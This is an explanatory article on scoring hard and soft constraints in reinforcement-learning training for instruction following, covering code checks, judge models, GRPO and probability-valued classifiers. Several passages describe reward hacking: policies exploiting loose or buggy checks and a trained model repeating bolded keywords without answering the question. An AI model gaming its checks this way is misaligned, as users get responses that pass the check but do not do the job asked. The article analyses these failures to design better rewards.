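# Scoring soft instructions with probabilities and hard instructions with pass-or-fail checks in language model training

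## Hard and soft constraints, and how scores train a model

Instruction following is a language model's ability to carry out a request while respecting the conditions attached to it. Developers increasingly train this ability by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a scoring procedure gives each response a number, and training makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. The result depends heavily on the scoring. A short program can check some conditions, such as a word limit. Other conditions, such as a warm tone, depend on meaning, and developers usually use a second language model to judge them, which returns either a verdict or a probability.

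Take a user who asks for a condolence note to a colleague, under 80 words, without the word "loss", in a warm but formal tone. The task is the note. The rest is a set of constraints, a constraint being one requirement that an instruction states or implies. The word limit and the ban on "loss" are hard constraints, because a program can decide from the text, by a fixed rule, whether the note satisfies them. The tone is a soft constraint: deciding it takes a judgment of meaning, style or tone. (One could also split it into two soft constraints, warmth and formality, and a note might well pass one and fail the other.)

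The program that counts the words is a binary verifier, a check that returns only 1 (satisfied) or 0 (not satisfied). For the tone, developers use a judge, a language model that is given the response and the constraint and asked whether, or how well, the response meets the constraint. A judge that answers only yes or no is also a binary verifier, so a score of 1 could come from either a rule or a judgment. A reward model is trained to output a number for a response directly. If that number represents the probability that the response satisfies a constraint, the model is a probability-valued reward model.

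*VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction between hard and soft constraints, and its training method checks the hard ones with code and the soft ones with a judge. The historical benchmark for hard constraints is IFEval, introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023). It has 541 prompts and 25 types of constraint that a program can check, such as word counts, required keywords and JSON output. By 2025, models with as few as 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. In response, *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench, which has 58 new constraint types.

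### "Hard" means checkable

In everyday speech, a hard requirement is one that nobody may break, and some researchers use the word that way. *U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a planning system in which users mark rules as hard if a plan must never violate them and as soft if they leave room for choice. Its example of a hard rule is "Include vegetarian options." In scoring, that rule would more likely count as soft, because a program cannot tell which dishes are vegetarian without a list prepared beforehand. In the condolence note, the hard constraint matters less than the soft one. The colleague will never notice that a note is slightly too long at 83 words, but a breezy note of 60 words could do real harm, and only the soft constraint rules it out.

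Hard constraints, which a rule can check, may be easy or difficult to satisfy. IFBench includes an instruction to write two declarative sentences for every question, and when Pyatkin and colleagues published the benchmark, models as strong as GPT-4.1 scored below 50% on it. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) had models draft structured documents under both hard and soft constraints. The frontier models scored close to the maximum on content requirements, which a judge graded, and differed much more on letter case, which a rule can check. For the weaker GPT-5 nano, however, adding judged constraints lowered the score faster than adding checkable ones. So neither kind seems to be more difficult in general.

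Many constraints can be treated as either hard or soft. To check for "three short paragraphs", a program needs a rule for where a paragraph ends. IFEval provides one by naming the separator in the prompt (a line of three asterisks, in one of its instruction types). Somebody also has to pick a threshold for "short", say 60 words. The check is then exact, but the user never gave that number. "Avoid jargon" can become a search for banned terms, which is repeatable but misses any term not on the list. A judge can consider the intended reader, but it may make errors that are harder to predict.

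Some checks use both a language model and code. *AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built from the long instructions that real software agents receive. To check "The abstract should be no less than 100 words", it uses a language model to find the abstract, then code to count the words. The count is exact, but only for the text the model picked out. *AGENTIF* classes keyword inclusion as a "semantic" constraint, along with tone, whereas Peng and colleagues class it as a hard constraint, but both check it with code.

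*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on IFEval-style constraints with rewards that came only from a language model's verdicts, and kept the exact rules for evaluation. The constraints were still hard in the sense used here, even though a language model scored them during training. *STAIF* (Hong, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 47% of the constraints in its 31,088 training instructions are soft and 53% hard, but classifying cases like "avoid jargon" differently would change those shares.

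### From scores to training

The model being trained is called the policy. A common way to train it on such scores is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. For each prompt, the policy samples a group of responses, 64 in the original work and 16 in that of Peng and colleagues. The scoring procedure gives each response a reward. GRPO converts each reward into an advantage, which measures how much better or worse the response scored than the rest of its group. It then adjusts the policy to make responses with positive advantage more likely and those with negative advantage less likely, and repeats the process with new samples from the updated policy.

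Write $\bar{r}$ for the mean reward of the group and $d$ for the standard deviation of its rewards. A response with reward $r_i$ then has the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{d}$$

Suppose the policy writes four condolence notes. Two binary verifiers check each note for length and the banned word, and a reward model gives a probability for the tone. Each note's reward is the average of its three scores.

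| Note | Under 80 words | No "loss" | Warm but formal | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | +1.41 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | −1.41 |

The mean reward is 0.6. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) computes the standard deviation by dividing the sum of squares by the group size, which here gives $\sqrt{(0.3^2 + 0 + 0 + 0.3^2)/4} \approx 0.212$. Dividing the 0.3 deviation from the mean by this gives $0.3/0.212 \approx 1.41$.

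GRPO in this form assigns the advantage of a response to every one of its tokens (the word fragments that a language model writes one at a time). Let $\rho$ be the probability of a token under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. Training maximizes the average over tokens of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big)$$

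minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. The clipping removes any incentive to push $\rho$ beyond a small band in a single round of updates. Note D shows the cost of working with one number per response. It has the best tone of the four, yet the update makes all of it less likely, tone included, because nothing in the number −1.41 separates the tone from the excess length. Notes B and C break different constraints, and the advantage term gives the policy no push from either.

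The formula also discards the absolute level of the rewards. If the four notes had scored 0.63, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.57, their advantages would have been the same, so a trivial difference in the probability for tone can drive an update as strongly as a large one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that, with pass-or-fail rewards, dividing by the standard deviation also enlarges the advantages for prompts that nearly every response passes or nearly every response fails. If one response in a group of 16 passes, its advantage is about 3.87. If eight pass, each of them gets 1. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean, so the group provides no information about which direction to update the model.

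### Preference scores and constraint probabilities

Many reward models produce something other than a probability for a constraint. In the work behind InstructGPT, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), labelers ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a reward model to reproduce the rankings pair by pair. The statistical assumption underneath is the Bradley–Terry model. If $r(y_w)$ and $r(y_l)$ are the scores of two responses to one prompt, the probability that a person prefers the first is

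$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\big(r(y_w) - r(y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 2 and 1 imply a 73% chance that a person prefers the first response, and so do scores of 102 and 101. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the constant added to both scores can vary from prompt to prompt without changing the comparison. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that the estimates converge to the true reward only up to an additive constant, so more data would not determine the zero point. The InstructGPT researchers chose a zero by adding a bias so that the labelers' own demonstrations scored 0 on average.

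A score of 1.3 for a condolence note therefore does not mean that the note is good, or that it is better than an email that scored 0.9 for a different prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) concludes that anyone who needs a calibrated probability from such a model must add a step to convert the scores. Even after conversion, the score would cover the response as a whole, and Hong and colleagues object that such holistic signals can make it unclear which constraints a response satisfied and which it broke.

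A probability-valued reward model takes the constraint as part of its input. For example, the classifier in *Instructions are all you need* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025) takes a response and one soft constraint and returns a number from 0 to 1. A score of 0.7 for "warm but formal" applies only to that constraint and does not depend on comparing the note with another. Readers' judgments can also show whether the score is accurate. If readers find only 40% of the notes scored 0.7 to be warm but formal, the model is overconfident.

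The missing zero point matters little for GRPO on its own, because subtracting the group mean cancels any constant. *DeepSeekMath* presents the method as a good match for reward models trained on comparisons. The missing zero point becomes a problem when a developer combines a preference score with a hard check, for example by multiplying them. Suppose two notes both have a preference score of −1, but only one stays under 80 words. The compliant note gets −1 × 1 = −1 and the overlong note gets −1 × 0 = 0, so the overlong note wins. Adding 3 to both preference scores makes no difference under Bradley–Terry, but the compliant note now wins by 2 to 0. If the developer uses a probability instead of a preference score, zero is fixed as the lowest value, so the product can never rank a note that fails the check above one that passes it.

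### Two ways to report results

Once every constraint has a verdict of 1 or 0, there are two natural summaries. (For a soft constraint with a probability, somebody has to choose a cut-off first.) For a response with verdicts $s_1, \dots, s_n$, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Replay Failures as Successes*, write them as

$$\text{all constraints met} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} s_i, \qquad \text{share of constraints met} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i$$

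The product equals 1 only when a response satisfies every constraint in the instruction, which is called strict success. Its average over a benchmark is the share of responses that meet all their constraints. A note that keeps to 80 words and gets the tone right but contains the banned word "loss" scores 0 by the product and 2/3 by the fraction of constraints met.

Papers use the term "instruction-level accuracy" for different measures. Zhou and colleagues call each constraint an "instruction", so their instruction-level accuracy is the share of constraints met, and their prompt-level accuracy is the strict measure. Zhang and colleagues use "instruction-level accuracy" for the strict measure, as does *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026), which states how its labels correspond to those of IFEval.

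The gap between the two numbers can be large:

| Model and benchmark | Constraints met | Responses meeting all | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 on IFEval | 83.57% | 76.89% | Zhou and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on CFBench | 73.14% | 36.0% | Ren and colleagues |
| o1-mini on AgentIF | 59.8% | 26.9% | Qi and colleagues |

The number of constraints per prompt explains much of this. IFEval prompts carry about 1.5 constraints on average. If GPT-4 had met each one independently with probability 0.8357, it would have satisfied all of them in roughly $0.8357^{1.5} \approx 76\%$ of prompts, almost exactly the reported figure. AgentIF instructions carry 11.9 on average, and the same calculation for o1-mini predicts about 0.2%, far below the actual 26.9%. Part of the gap arises because the number of constraints varies between instructions and conditional constraints don't apply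 when nothing triggers them. The rest suggests that failures cluster, with some responses breaking many constraints and others none. Reporting both figures is useful because an average over constraints cannot show this clustering.

A response can also do well on both measures without doing its job. "With deepest sympathy" is under 80 words, avoids "loss" and is arguably warm and formal, but few people would accept it as the note they asked for. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates the request from the constraints and rates the answer to the request on its own.

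## Pass-or-fail checks for hard constraints

A program checks an instruction such as "under 80 words" in four steps. It takes the parameter from the instruction (a limit of 80), parses the response into units it can count or compare, applies the rule, and returns a 1 or a 0. A benchmark usually supplies the parameter. For example, *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an IFEval request for a blog post of at least 400 words, which is stored with the relation ("at least") and the number (400). In training on free-form instructions, a language model often has to extract the parameter. Parsing also requires deciding what belongs to the response. With reasoning models, for example, Peng and colleagues delete the model's reasoning and evaluate only the final answer.

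For the condolence note, the two checks could look like this:

```
word_limit(response, limit):
    words = split response at spaces and line breaks
    if number of words < limit: return 1
    otherwise: return 0

forbidden_word(response, word):
    if lowercase(response) contains lowercase(word): return 0
    otherwise: return 1
```

Both checks can err in either direction. The first counts "kind-hearted" as one word, so a note with three such compounds may pass at 79 words when a reader who counts each part would get 82. Markdown, the plain-text markup that chat models use for headings and bold type, causes the opposite error. The check counts a free-standing "#" or bullet mark as a word, so a note with 79 real words and a heading mark is counted as 80 and fails.

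The second check fails any note that mentions a blossom, because "blossom" contains "loss". Matching whole words fixes this but lets "losses" through, which the user presumably didn't want either. If the model adds a remark such as "I have left out the word 'loss', as you asked", the response fails because of the quoted word, although the note itself complies. And if the model puts only the last two letters of "loss" in bold, the asterisks split the string, so the check misses a word that the reader can still see.

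### Strict and loose scoring

Zhou and colleagues give the example of an email that must end with "P.S. I do like the cake". If a model puts the sentence in bold, a plain string match fails the response. IFEval therefore reports two scores. Strict scoring checks the response as written. Loose scoring checks eight versions of the response and passes it if any version passes. The eight are the original and every version made by removing the asterisks, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these. Removing the first line is meant to handle openers like "Sure, here it is:".

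Loose scoring raised the share of prompts on which GPT-4 met every constraint from 76.89% to 79.30%, and that of the weaker PaLM 2 S from 43.07% to 46.95%. Some of that increase may come from responses that should have failed. For example, an 83-word condolence note passes a loose check for fewer than 80 words if its last line has at least four words, because the check can drop that line. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this problem and use the loose score to complement the strict one. The loose score looks like a poor training reward, since the policy could learn to break constraints in a line that the check drops.

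Strict checks seem to err mostly by failing responses that should pass. For *CAPITU* (2026), a benchmark in Brazilian Portuguese, a human annotator judged 100 cases without seeing the program's results. The annotator agreed with the program on 92 cases, and in the other eight the program had failed a response that the annotator passed. The program failed 47 responses in total, so about one in six of those results was wrong. None of its 53 passes was wrong, but with so few passes, a false-pass rate of a few percent could easily have gone unseen. The mistakes came from three functions, including a bullet-list check whose criteria didn't match the wording of the prompt.

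Mathematics, where programs compare a model's answer with a reference answer, shows a similar pattern. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such programs, reports that at least 99% of the answers they accept are correct, but that they accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers. Results depend heavily on configuration, with four set-ups accepting between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same list of equivalent answers. The review also describes a checker that accepts answers off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or larger. Because this error is consistent, a policy could learn to rely on it.

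### Writing checks at scale

People wrote the 25 checks in IFEval and the 58 in Pyatkin and colleagues' benchmark by hand. Hand-written functions can be reused with new parameters and in new combinations. *Toward Verifiable Instruction-Following Alignment for Retrieval Augmented Generation* starts with fewer than 100 hand-written instructions, combines them by rule, and uses models to reword them and write verification code, producing more than 100,000 training examples.

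A language model can also write new checks for each instruction. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline in which a model lists the hard constraints in an instruction and writes a Python function to check each one. The system then runs each function on the response. If the code crashes, the model uses the error message to correct it.

This repair step catches code that doesn't run, but not code that runs and applies the wrong rule. VerIF, the next method from the same group (Peng and colleagues), has this kind of error even in its prompt for writing code. The prompt's example solution for "The word 'huge' should appear 3 times" counts every occurrence of those four letters, so it also counts "hugely". Peng and colleagues inspected the generated scripts by hand and found almost no errors, but a reviewer who reads a script for its logic may not think of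 "hugely".

*RECAST* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) derives constraints from existing responses. Nine extractor programs find properties of the responses, such as the number of paragraphs or the presence of a keyword. Each property becomes a constraint with its own check, and at least one response is known to satisfy it. For tone, style and other soft constraints, a language model proposes candidates and a filter removes those that the response doesn't meet.

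In RECAST, a program checks each rule-based constraint and a judge checks each of the others. Both return 0 or 1, and the reward is the average over all constraints. Reinforcement learning with this reward brought modest gains over fine-tuning on the same data. The average score on the RECAST test set rose from 30.5% to 32.0% for a Llama model and from 31.3% to 32.3% for a Qwen model. On the most difficult prompts, the Qwen model satisfied every rule-based constraint 11% of the time, up from 5%.

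On the easiest prompts in the same test, Gemini 2.5 Pro satisfied all the judged constraints 91.5% of the time and all the rule-based ones 25.5% of the time. Counting and formatting may be that difficult for models, but a judge that passes near misses would produce the same gap, and the test can't distinguish between the two explanations.

### VerIF: a program for hard constraints, a judge for soft ones

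VerIF is the most direct test of dividing the work in this way. Its pilot experiment uses the IFBench from Peng and colleagues' *Agentic Reward Modeling*, which tests whether a scoring method picks the right response from a pair. It has 444 pairs, each with one response that satisfies every constraint and one that breaks at least one. A different benchmark, also called IFBench, comes from Pyatkin and colleagues. It has 300 prompts with hard constraints only and tests the model that writes the responses, so scores on the two benchmarks are not comparable.

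In the pilot, Peng and colleagues compared three methods. The first used model-written code to check every constraint, the second used a language model as a judge, and the third used code for the hard constraints and a judge for the soft ones. The two judges were QwQ-32B, which reasons at length before it answers, and Qwen2.5-72B, a larger model that doesn't. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each method picked the right response.

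| Method | Rejected response breaks only hard constraints | Breaks only soft constraints | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code alone | 60.6 | 13.2 | 48.6 |
| QwQ-32B alone | 31.5 | 48.1 | 37.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B alone | 19.7 | 45.3 | 28.6 |
| Code and QwQ-32B | 61.3 | 48.1 | 58.1 |

Most of these methods score well below the 50% expected from a coin toss, probably because the benchmark counts ties as misses. For example, if the rejected note is too breezy but keeps to its word limit, the word-count check gives both notes a 1. Code's 13.2% on the soft pairs would then mean that it rarely told the two responses apart, not that it scored the wrong one higher in the other 86.8% of pairs. If every miss were a tie and a coin decided it, code alone would reach about 80% on the hard pairs and 57% on the soft ones.

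*Agentic Reward Modeling* offers some support for this reading. There, Peng and colleagues added the average of the code verdicts to the score of a preference reward model, which is a decimal number and almost never ties. That combination picked the right response in 75.5% of the same pairs. When a language model's direct score replaced the code checks, the figure fell to 60.4%. (Another model wrote the code there, so the comparison with VerIF's 48.6% is loose.)

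Counting ties as misses is reasonable for training, because GRPO can't learn from a tie which response to favor. The pilot figures are therefore close to the share of pairs in which a method would push the policy in the right direction.

Accuracy also varied considerably within the hard and soft categories. Code was right in 76% of keyword cases, 53% of length cases and 39% of format cases. The QwQ judge reached 73% on style but 31% on content, about the same as its 29% on length.

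#### Reward and training data

VerIF turns the two kinds of verdict into one reward. Let $h$ be 1 if the response satisfies all the hard constraints and 0 otherwise, and let $s$ be the same for the soft constraints. The reward is

$$R = \frac{h + s}{2}$$

so it can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. A response that breaks one soft constraint out of five gets the same $s = 0$ as one that breaks all five. RECAST's average over single constraints would separate them. Peng and colleagues chose the coarser version partly for speed, since the judge can then assess all the soft constraints in one pass. (They mention multiplying the two bits as an alternative.)

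The training set has about 22,000 instructions with an average of 6.2 constraints each. As in RECAST, the constraints come from existing responses. A Llama model described properties of each response, such as its style, and a script derived length limits from its actual length. The paper's main text classes format constraints as hard, but the preprint by Peng and colleagues counts them as soft in its statistics, because a program can't easily verify a requirement such as a hierarchical structure. By that count, 77.7% of the constraints are soft.

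Peng and colleagues trained two models with GRPO. One was Tülu 3 SFT, an open model that had been trained only to imitate example responses. The comparison is the finished Tülu 3, which started from the same point and was then trained on roughly 271,000 preference pairs, followed by program checks.

| Benchmark | Tülu 3 SFT | With VerIF | Finished Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, all constraints met | 68.4 | 84.5 | 79.7 |
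| Multi-IF, third turn of a conversation | 40.3 | 54.0 | 51.2 |
| SysBench, rules in a system prompt | 33.2 | 54.7 | 48.9 |
| FollowBench | 62.0 | 68.6 | 70.3 |
| CFBench | 32.0 | 42.0 | 43.0 |

The second model, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, also improved on all five benchmarks, rising from 59.9% to 75.6% on IFEval and from 37% to 44% on CFBench. The IFEval gains should be discounted somewhat because the researchers used IFEval to decide which checkpoint to keep, a problem that doesn't affect the other four benchmarks. General skills held up, and the Tülu model's score on grade-school mathematics rose from 78.8% to 83.4%.

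#### Removing one part at a time

To find out which part of the reward mattered, Peng and colleagues repeated the Tülu training with parts removed or replaced.

| Hard constraints scored by | Soft constraints scored by | IFEval | Multi-IF | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | QwQ-32B | 84.5 | 54.0 | 42.0 |
| QwQ-32B | QwQ-32B | 81.7 | 51.2 | 41.0 |
| Nothing | QwQ-32B | 76.2 | 52.0 | 39.0 |
| Code | Nothing | 74.7 | 46.0 | 32.0 |
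| Code | Qwen2.5-72B | 76.9 | 48.5 | 38.0 |

Training on code checks alone left the CFBench score unchanged at 32.0. In the preprint, which gives different CFBench figures, the score fell from 63 to 59. More surprisingly, code-only training also did worse than rewarding only the soft constraints on IFEval, which contains nothing but hard constraints. Peng and colleagues suggest that code-only training suffers because most of the constraints in their data are soft, so it discards most of the training signal. Models do learn a lot from program checks when the data is rich in hard constraints, as the experiments of Pyatkin and colleagues below show.

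When the judge also scored the hard constraints, the IFEval score fell by only 2.8 points, much less than expected from the pilot. Replacing QwQ with the non-reasoning Qwen model lowered the score by 7.6 points. Peng and colleagues think that judging several soft constraints in one pass requires step-by-step reasoning.

That reasoning takes a lot of computation. On eight GPUs, QwQ took about 180 seconds to score one batch of 512 responses, roughly 80% of the time for each training step. To reduce this, the researchers collected about 130,000 of QwQ's written assessments and trained a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate them. This small verifier takes 120 seconds on one GPU, about a twelfth of the computation. A policy trained with it scored 80.0% on IFEval and 49.5% on SysBench, against 84.5% and 54.7% with QwQ. With the same 7-billion-parameter model before it was trained on the assessments,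 the scores were 77.1% and 42.7%. Peng and colleagues call the small verifier competitive. That is fair for FollowBench, where the policy scored 68.8% against 68.6% with QwQ, but generous for IFEval.

### Guarantees of a correct check

A correct check returns the same result for the same response every time, so any difference in reward between two responses comes from their text, not from chance in the scoring. Style can't affect the result either, so a graceful, confident note of 83 words fails the word limit just as a clumsy one does.

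A response can pass a check and still be bad, and the rule itself may not capture what the user wanted. A user who bans the word "loss" from a condolence note probably wants to avoid a cliché, but a note that bluntly says "now that she is dead" would also pass. Some evaluators guard against responses that pass on a technicality. In an Arabic version of IFEval, *Jais 2* (2026) gives zero to any response that is incoherent, highly repetitive or in the wrong language, however many explicit constraints it satisfies.

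### Transfer to new constraints, and its price

A policy trained on 25 checks might learn to follow instructions precisely, or it might learn only to pass those 25 checks. Pyatkin and colleagues tested this by writing 29 more constraints for training and combining them with those of IFEval. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Tülu model on the combined set with GRPO, using program checks as the only reward. Its IFEval score rose from 81.1% to 92.2%, and its score on their IFBench, which contains none of the constraint types used in training, rose from 25.5% to 44.6%.

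The skill transfers, though unevenly. Performance on IFBench rose from 7.0% to 48.1% for constraints about words, but only from 45.3% to 53.1% for constraints about counting. Variety in the training data helped. Training on up to five or six constraints per prompt worked better than training on up to three, even though the test prompts never have more than three. Models trained only on limits outside the test range (for example, 20 to 40 sentences when the tests used 1 to 20) scored lower than models trained on a range that included the test range.

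Dong and colleagues found that models are still sensitive to such details. They gave each IFEval prompt ten close variants, with new wording, an added distractor or a changed number, and counted a success only if a model passed all ten. GPT-5, the most reliable model in the comparison, fell from 95.9% on the original prompts to about 78%. This is still better than the 66% expected if it passed each variant independently 95.9% of the time, so its failures cluster on particular prompts. The score of the small Qwen3-0.6B fell by 61.8% in relative terms.

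Training on program checks alone lowers the quality of the responses. After this training, the score of Pyatkin and colleagues' Tülu model fell from 33.5% to 21.3% on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge compares answers to ordinary requests. GPT-4.1 also rated the model's responses lower than those from before the training when it judged how well they answered the prompt with the constraint left out. In one case, the prompt asked for the most profitable price at a flower shop and required certain keywords, highlighted text and at least 972 words. The trained model repeated the keywords in bold many times without addressing the price.

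To fix this, Pyatkin and colleagues added a preference reward model. If a response earned any reward from the program checks, they added 1 to that reward when its preference score was above a threshold and subtracted 0.5 when it wasn't. AlpacaEval recovered to 31.6%, and IFEval remained high at 86.1%. IFBench fell to 30%, which left only about 4.5 of the 19 points gained on unseen constraints, though they describe the loss in instruction following as slight. The two runs also differed in other settings, such as the number of responses per prompt, so the preference reward may not account for the whole difference.

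Models trained with VerIF showed no comparable fall. The Tülu model's AlpacaEval score rose from 7.9% to 22.0%, and the distilled DeepSeek model's slipped from 16.6% to 15.5%. The judge's half of the reward may have protected quality, but that Tülu model's score also started much lower and had less room to fall.

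## Training a classifier to give a probability for each soft constraint

A reasoning judge like the one in VerIF can score a soft constraint such as "warm but formal", but it is slow. Ren and colleagues replace it with a classifier, a small model that reads a response and one constraint and returns a probability without generating any text. A classifier needs labeled examples, which usually means paying people to read responses. Ren and colleagues instead label a response as satisfying a constraint if the prompt contained that constraint. Researchers call labels that come from a rule instead of a human reader pseudo-labels.

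### Labels from prompts

The pipeline starts with 3,000 simple instructions from existing datasets. GPT-4o generates five constraints for each, using a list of types such as tone, audience and role. Ren and colleagues add the constraints one at a time, so each instruction becomes five increasingly long prompts. The finished set has 13,570 prompts, and about 60% of the constraints in them are soft.

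The policy writes a response to each version. Let $c_k$ be the constraint added at step $k$, and let $o_k$ be the response written with the first $k$ constraints in the prompt. Each soft constraint then provides two training examples:

- $(o_k, c_k)$ with label 1, because the prompt contained $c_k$
- $(o_{k-1}, c_k)$ with label 0, because the prompt stopped one constraint short of it

Suppose the condolence instruction gains "under 80 words" at the first step and "warm but formal" at the second. The note written for the first prompt gets a 0 for tone, and the note written for the second gets a 1. (A program handles the word limit, so it needs no classifier.)

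Adding the constraints one at a time means the two prompts differ only in the constraint being classified, so that constraint is the only systematic difference between the responses. If the pair instead consisted of a response to the bare instruction and a response written under all five constraints, the responses would differ in many ways, and the classifier could predict the label for tone from another feature, such as the length of the note.

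One published pair concerns a story in which Kathy spreads rumors about Sue. The constraint is to set a time limit on a role-play. The response written with the constraint spreads the events over a week, with the first rumor on Monday and the argument on Thursday, and is correctly labeled 1. The response written without it names the characters and their conflict but mentions no time limit, and is correctly labeled 0.

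Labels taken from prompts won't always be correct. *RLCD* (2023), an earlier method, also gets its labels this way. It writes one prompt that encourages a quality such as harmlessness and one that discourages it, then marks the response to the first as preferred without scoring either. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) argues that the preferred response isn't guaranteed to be better, since the model may misunderstand the prompt and its sampling is random. Its method therefore adds a step in which the model scores both responses.

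The objection applies more strongly to the classifier's labels than to *RLCD*. *RLCD* only needs one response to be better than the other, whereas a label of 0 means that the response fails the constraint outright. But a condolence note is likely to be warm and formal even if nobody asks for that. Ren, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Trade-off*, an earlier version of the same work, assumed that the response written without the constraint does not satisfy it. The published version makes the more plausible assumption that the response written with the constraint follows it more closely, but it still uses labels of 1 and 0.

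Responses often meet constraints that nobody stated, which is why RECAST and VerIF can derive constraints from existing responses. In *Constraint Back-translation Improves Complex Instruction Following of Large Language Models*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2024) did the same with 4,500 responses and found enough constraints to attach six to eight to each instruction. We can't use this result to estimate how often the 0 labels of Ren and colleagues are wrong, because Qi and colleagues chose constraints to fit the responses. In Ren and colleagues' method, GPT-4o proposes constraints before any response exists and is prompted to make the instruction more difficult, so responses should meet these constraints by accident less often.

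Some constraint types still seem likely to produce wrong labels. The list that Ren and colleagues give GPT-4o includes exclusions such as "No responses about political topics", which almost any answer about cooking would satisfy even without the instruction. It also includes deliberately contradictory constraints, such as a five-character quotation of 1,000 words, which no response can satisfy, so every label of 1 would be wrong.

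Ordinary constraints will also produce some false positive labels. On CFBench, a benchmark that mixes hard and soft constraints, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct meets 80% of the constraints. If it does equally well on the training prompts, about a fifth of the positive labels are wrong.

### From two logits to a probability

The classifier begins as an ordinary chat model with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. Ren and colleagues fine-tune it for three passes over 14,058 examples. Its input is the response and the constraint joined together, and its output is two numbers called logits, $z_0$ for "not satisfied" and $z_1$ for "satisfied". The softmax function turns them into a probability:

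$$f(o, c) = \frac{e^{z_1}}{e^{z_0} + e^{z_1}} = \sigma(z_1 - z_0)$$

For example, logits of 0.2 and 1.6 differ by 1.4, which gives a probability of 0.80. The classifier uses $\sigma$ to compare two answers about a single response, whereas the Bradley–Terry model uses it to compare two responses. The classifier's scale therefore has a fixed midpoint of 0.5, which always corresponds to equal logits.

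Training minimizes the binary cross-entropy loss, summed here over the constraints of one instruction:

$$L = -\sum_{k=1}^{n} \Big[\log f(o_k, c_k) + \log\big(1 - f(o_{k-1}, c_k)\big)\Big]$$

The first term covers the examples with label 1. For such an example, the loss is 0.11 if the classifier outputs 0.9, 0.69 if it outputs 0.5, and 2.30 if it outputs 0.1. The second term covers the examples with label 0, and the losses are reversed. Because confident mistakes add so much loss, the classifier does best to output an intermediate probability when similar responses appear with both labels.

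A short calculation shows how far it should hedge. Fix one constraint and take a set of responses that the classifier can't tell apart. Suppose this set contains a share $a$ of all the responses written with the constraint and a share $b$ of all those written without it. The training data has equal numbers of both, so the set adds an amount to the loss that is proportional to

$$-a \log f - b \log(1 - f)$$

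Setting the derivative to zero gives $a/f = b/(1-f)$, and therefore

$$f = \frac{a}{a + b}$$

If the classifier gives the same output for every response in a set, cross-entropy is lowest when that output equals the fraction of those responses that came from the prompt with the constraint. Training with cross-entropy therefore pushes the output toward the probability that the prompt contained the constraint, given the response. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014) interprets the loss in the same way for a network that learns to distinguish real data from generated data, where the output estimates the probability that a sample came from the real data.

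Ren and colleagues describe $f$ as the probability that the response satisfies the constraint. That is a different event, and the two probabilities can differ greatly.

### Satisfying a constraint and being asked to

Take a hypothetical constraint. Of the responses written with it in the prompt, 90% satisfy it. Of those written without it, 40% satisfy it anyway. Assume that the classifier can tell perfectly whether a response satisfies the constraint, and that nothing else about the response gives away its prompt. The best possible output for a satisfying response is then

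$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.4} \approx 0.69$$

and for a failing response it is

$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.6} \approx 0.14$$

So a classifier that makes no error on a flawless response gives it 0.69, and more training data would only bring the output closer to 0.69.

The numbers depend on the constraint. The rows below are all hypothetical.

| Satisfied when the prompt includes it | Satisfied when it doesn't | Best output, satisfying response | Best output, failing response |
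|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 40% | 0.69 | 0.14 |
| 99% | 95% | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| 10% | 2% | 0.83 | 0.48 |

The third row could be the ban on political topics. Nearly every response complies, so compliance gives almost no information about the prompt, and a compliant response gets 0.51. The fourth row is a very difficult constraint that nearly every response fails, so failure also gives almost no information about the prompt, and a failing response gets 0.48. An output near 0.5 can therefore mean "almost certainly satisfied" for one constraint and "certainly failed" for another.

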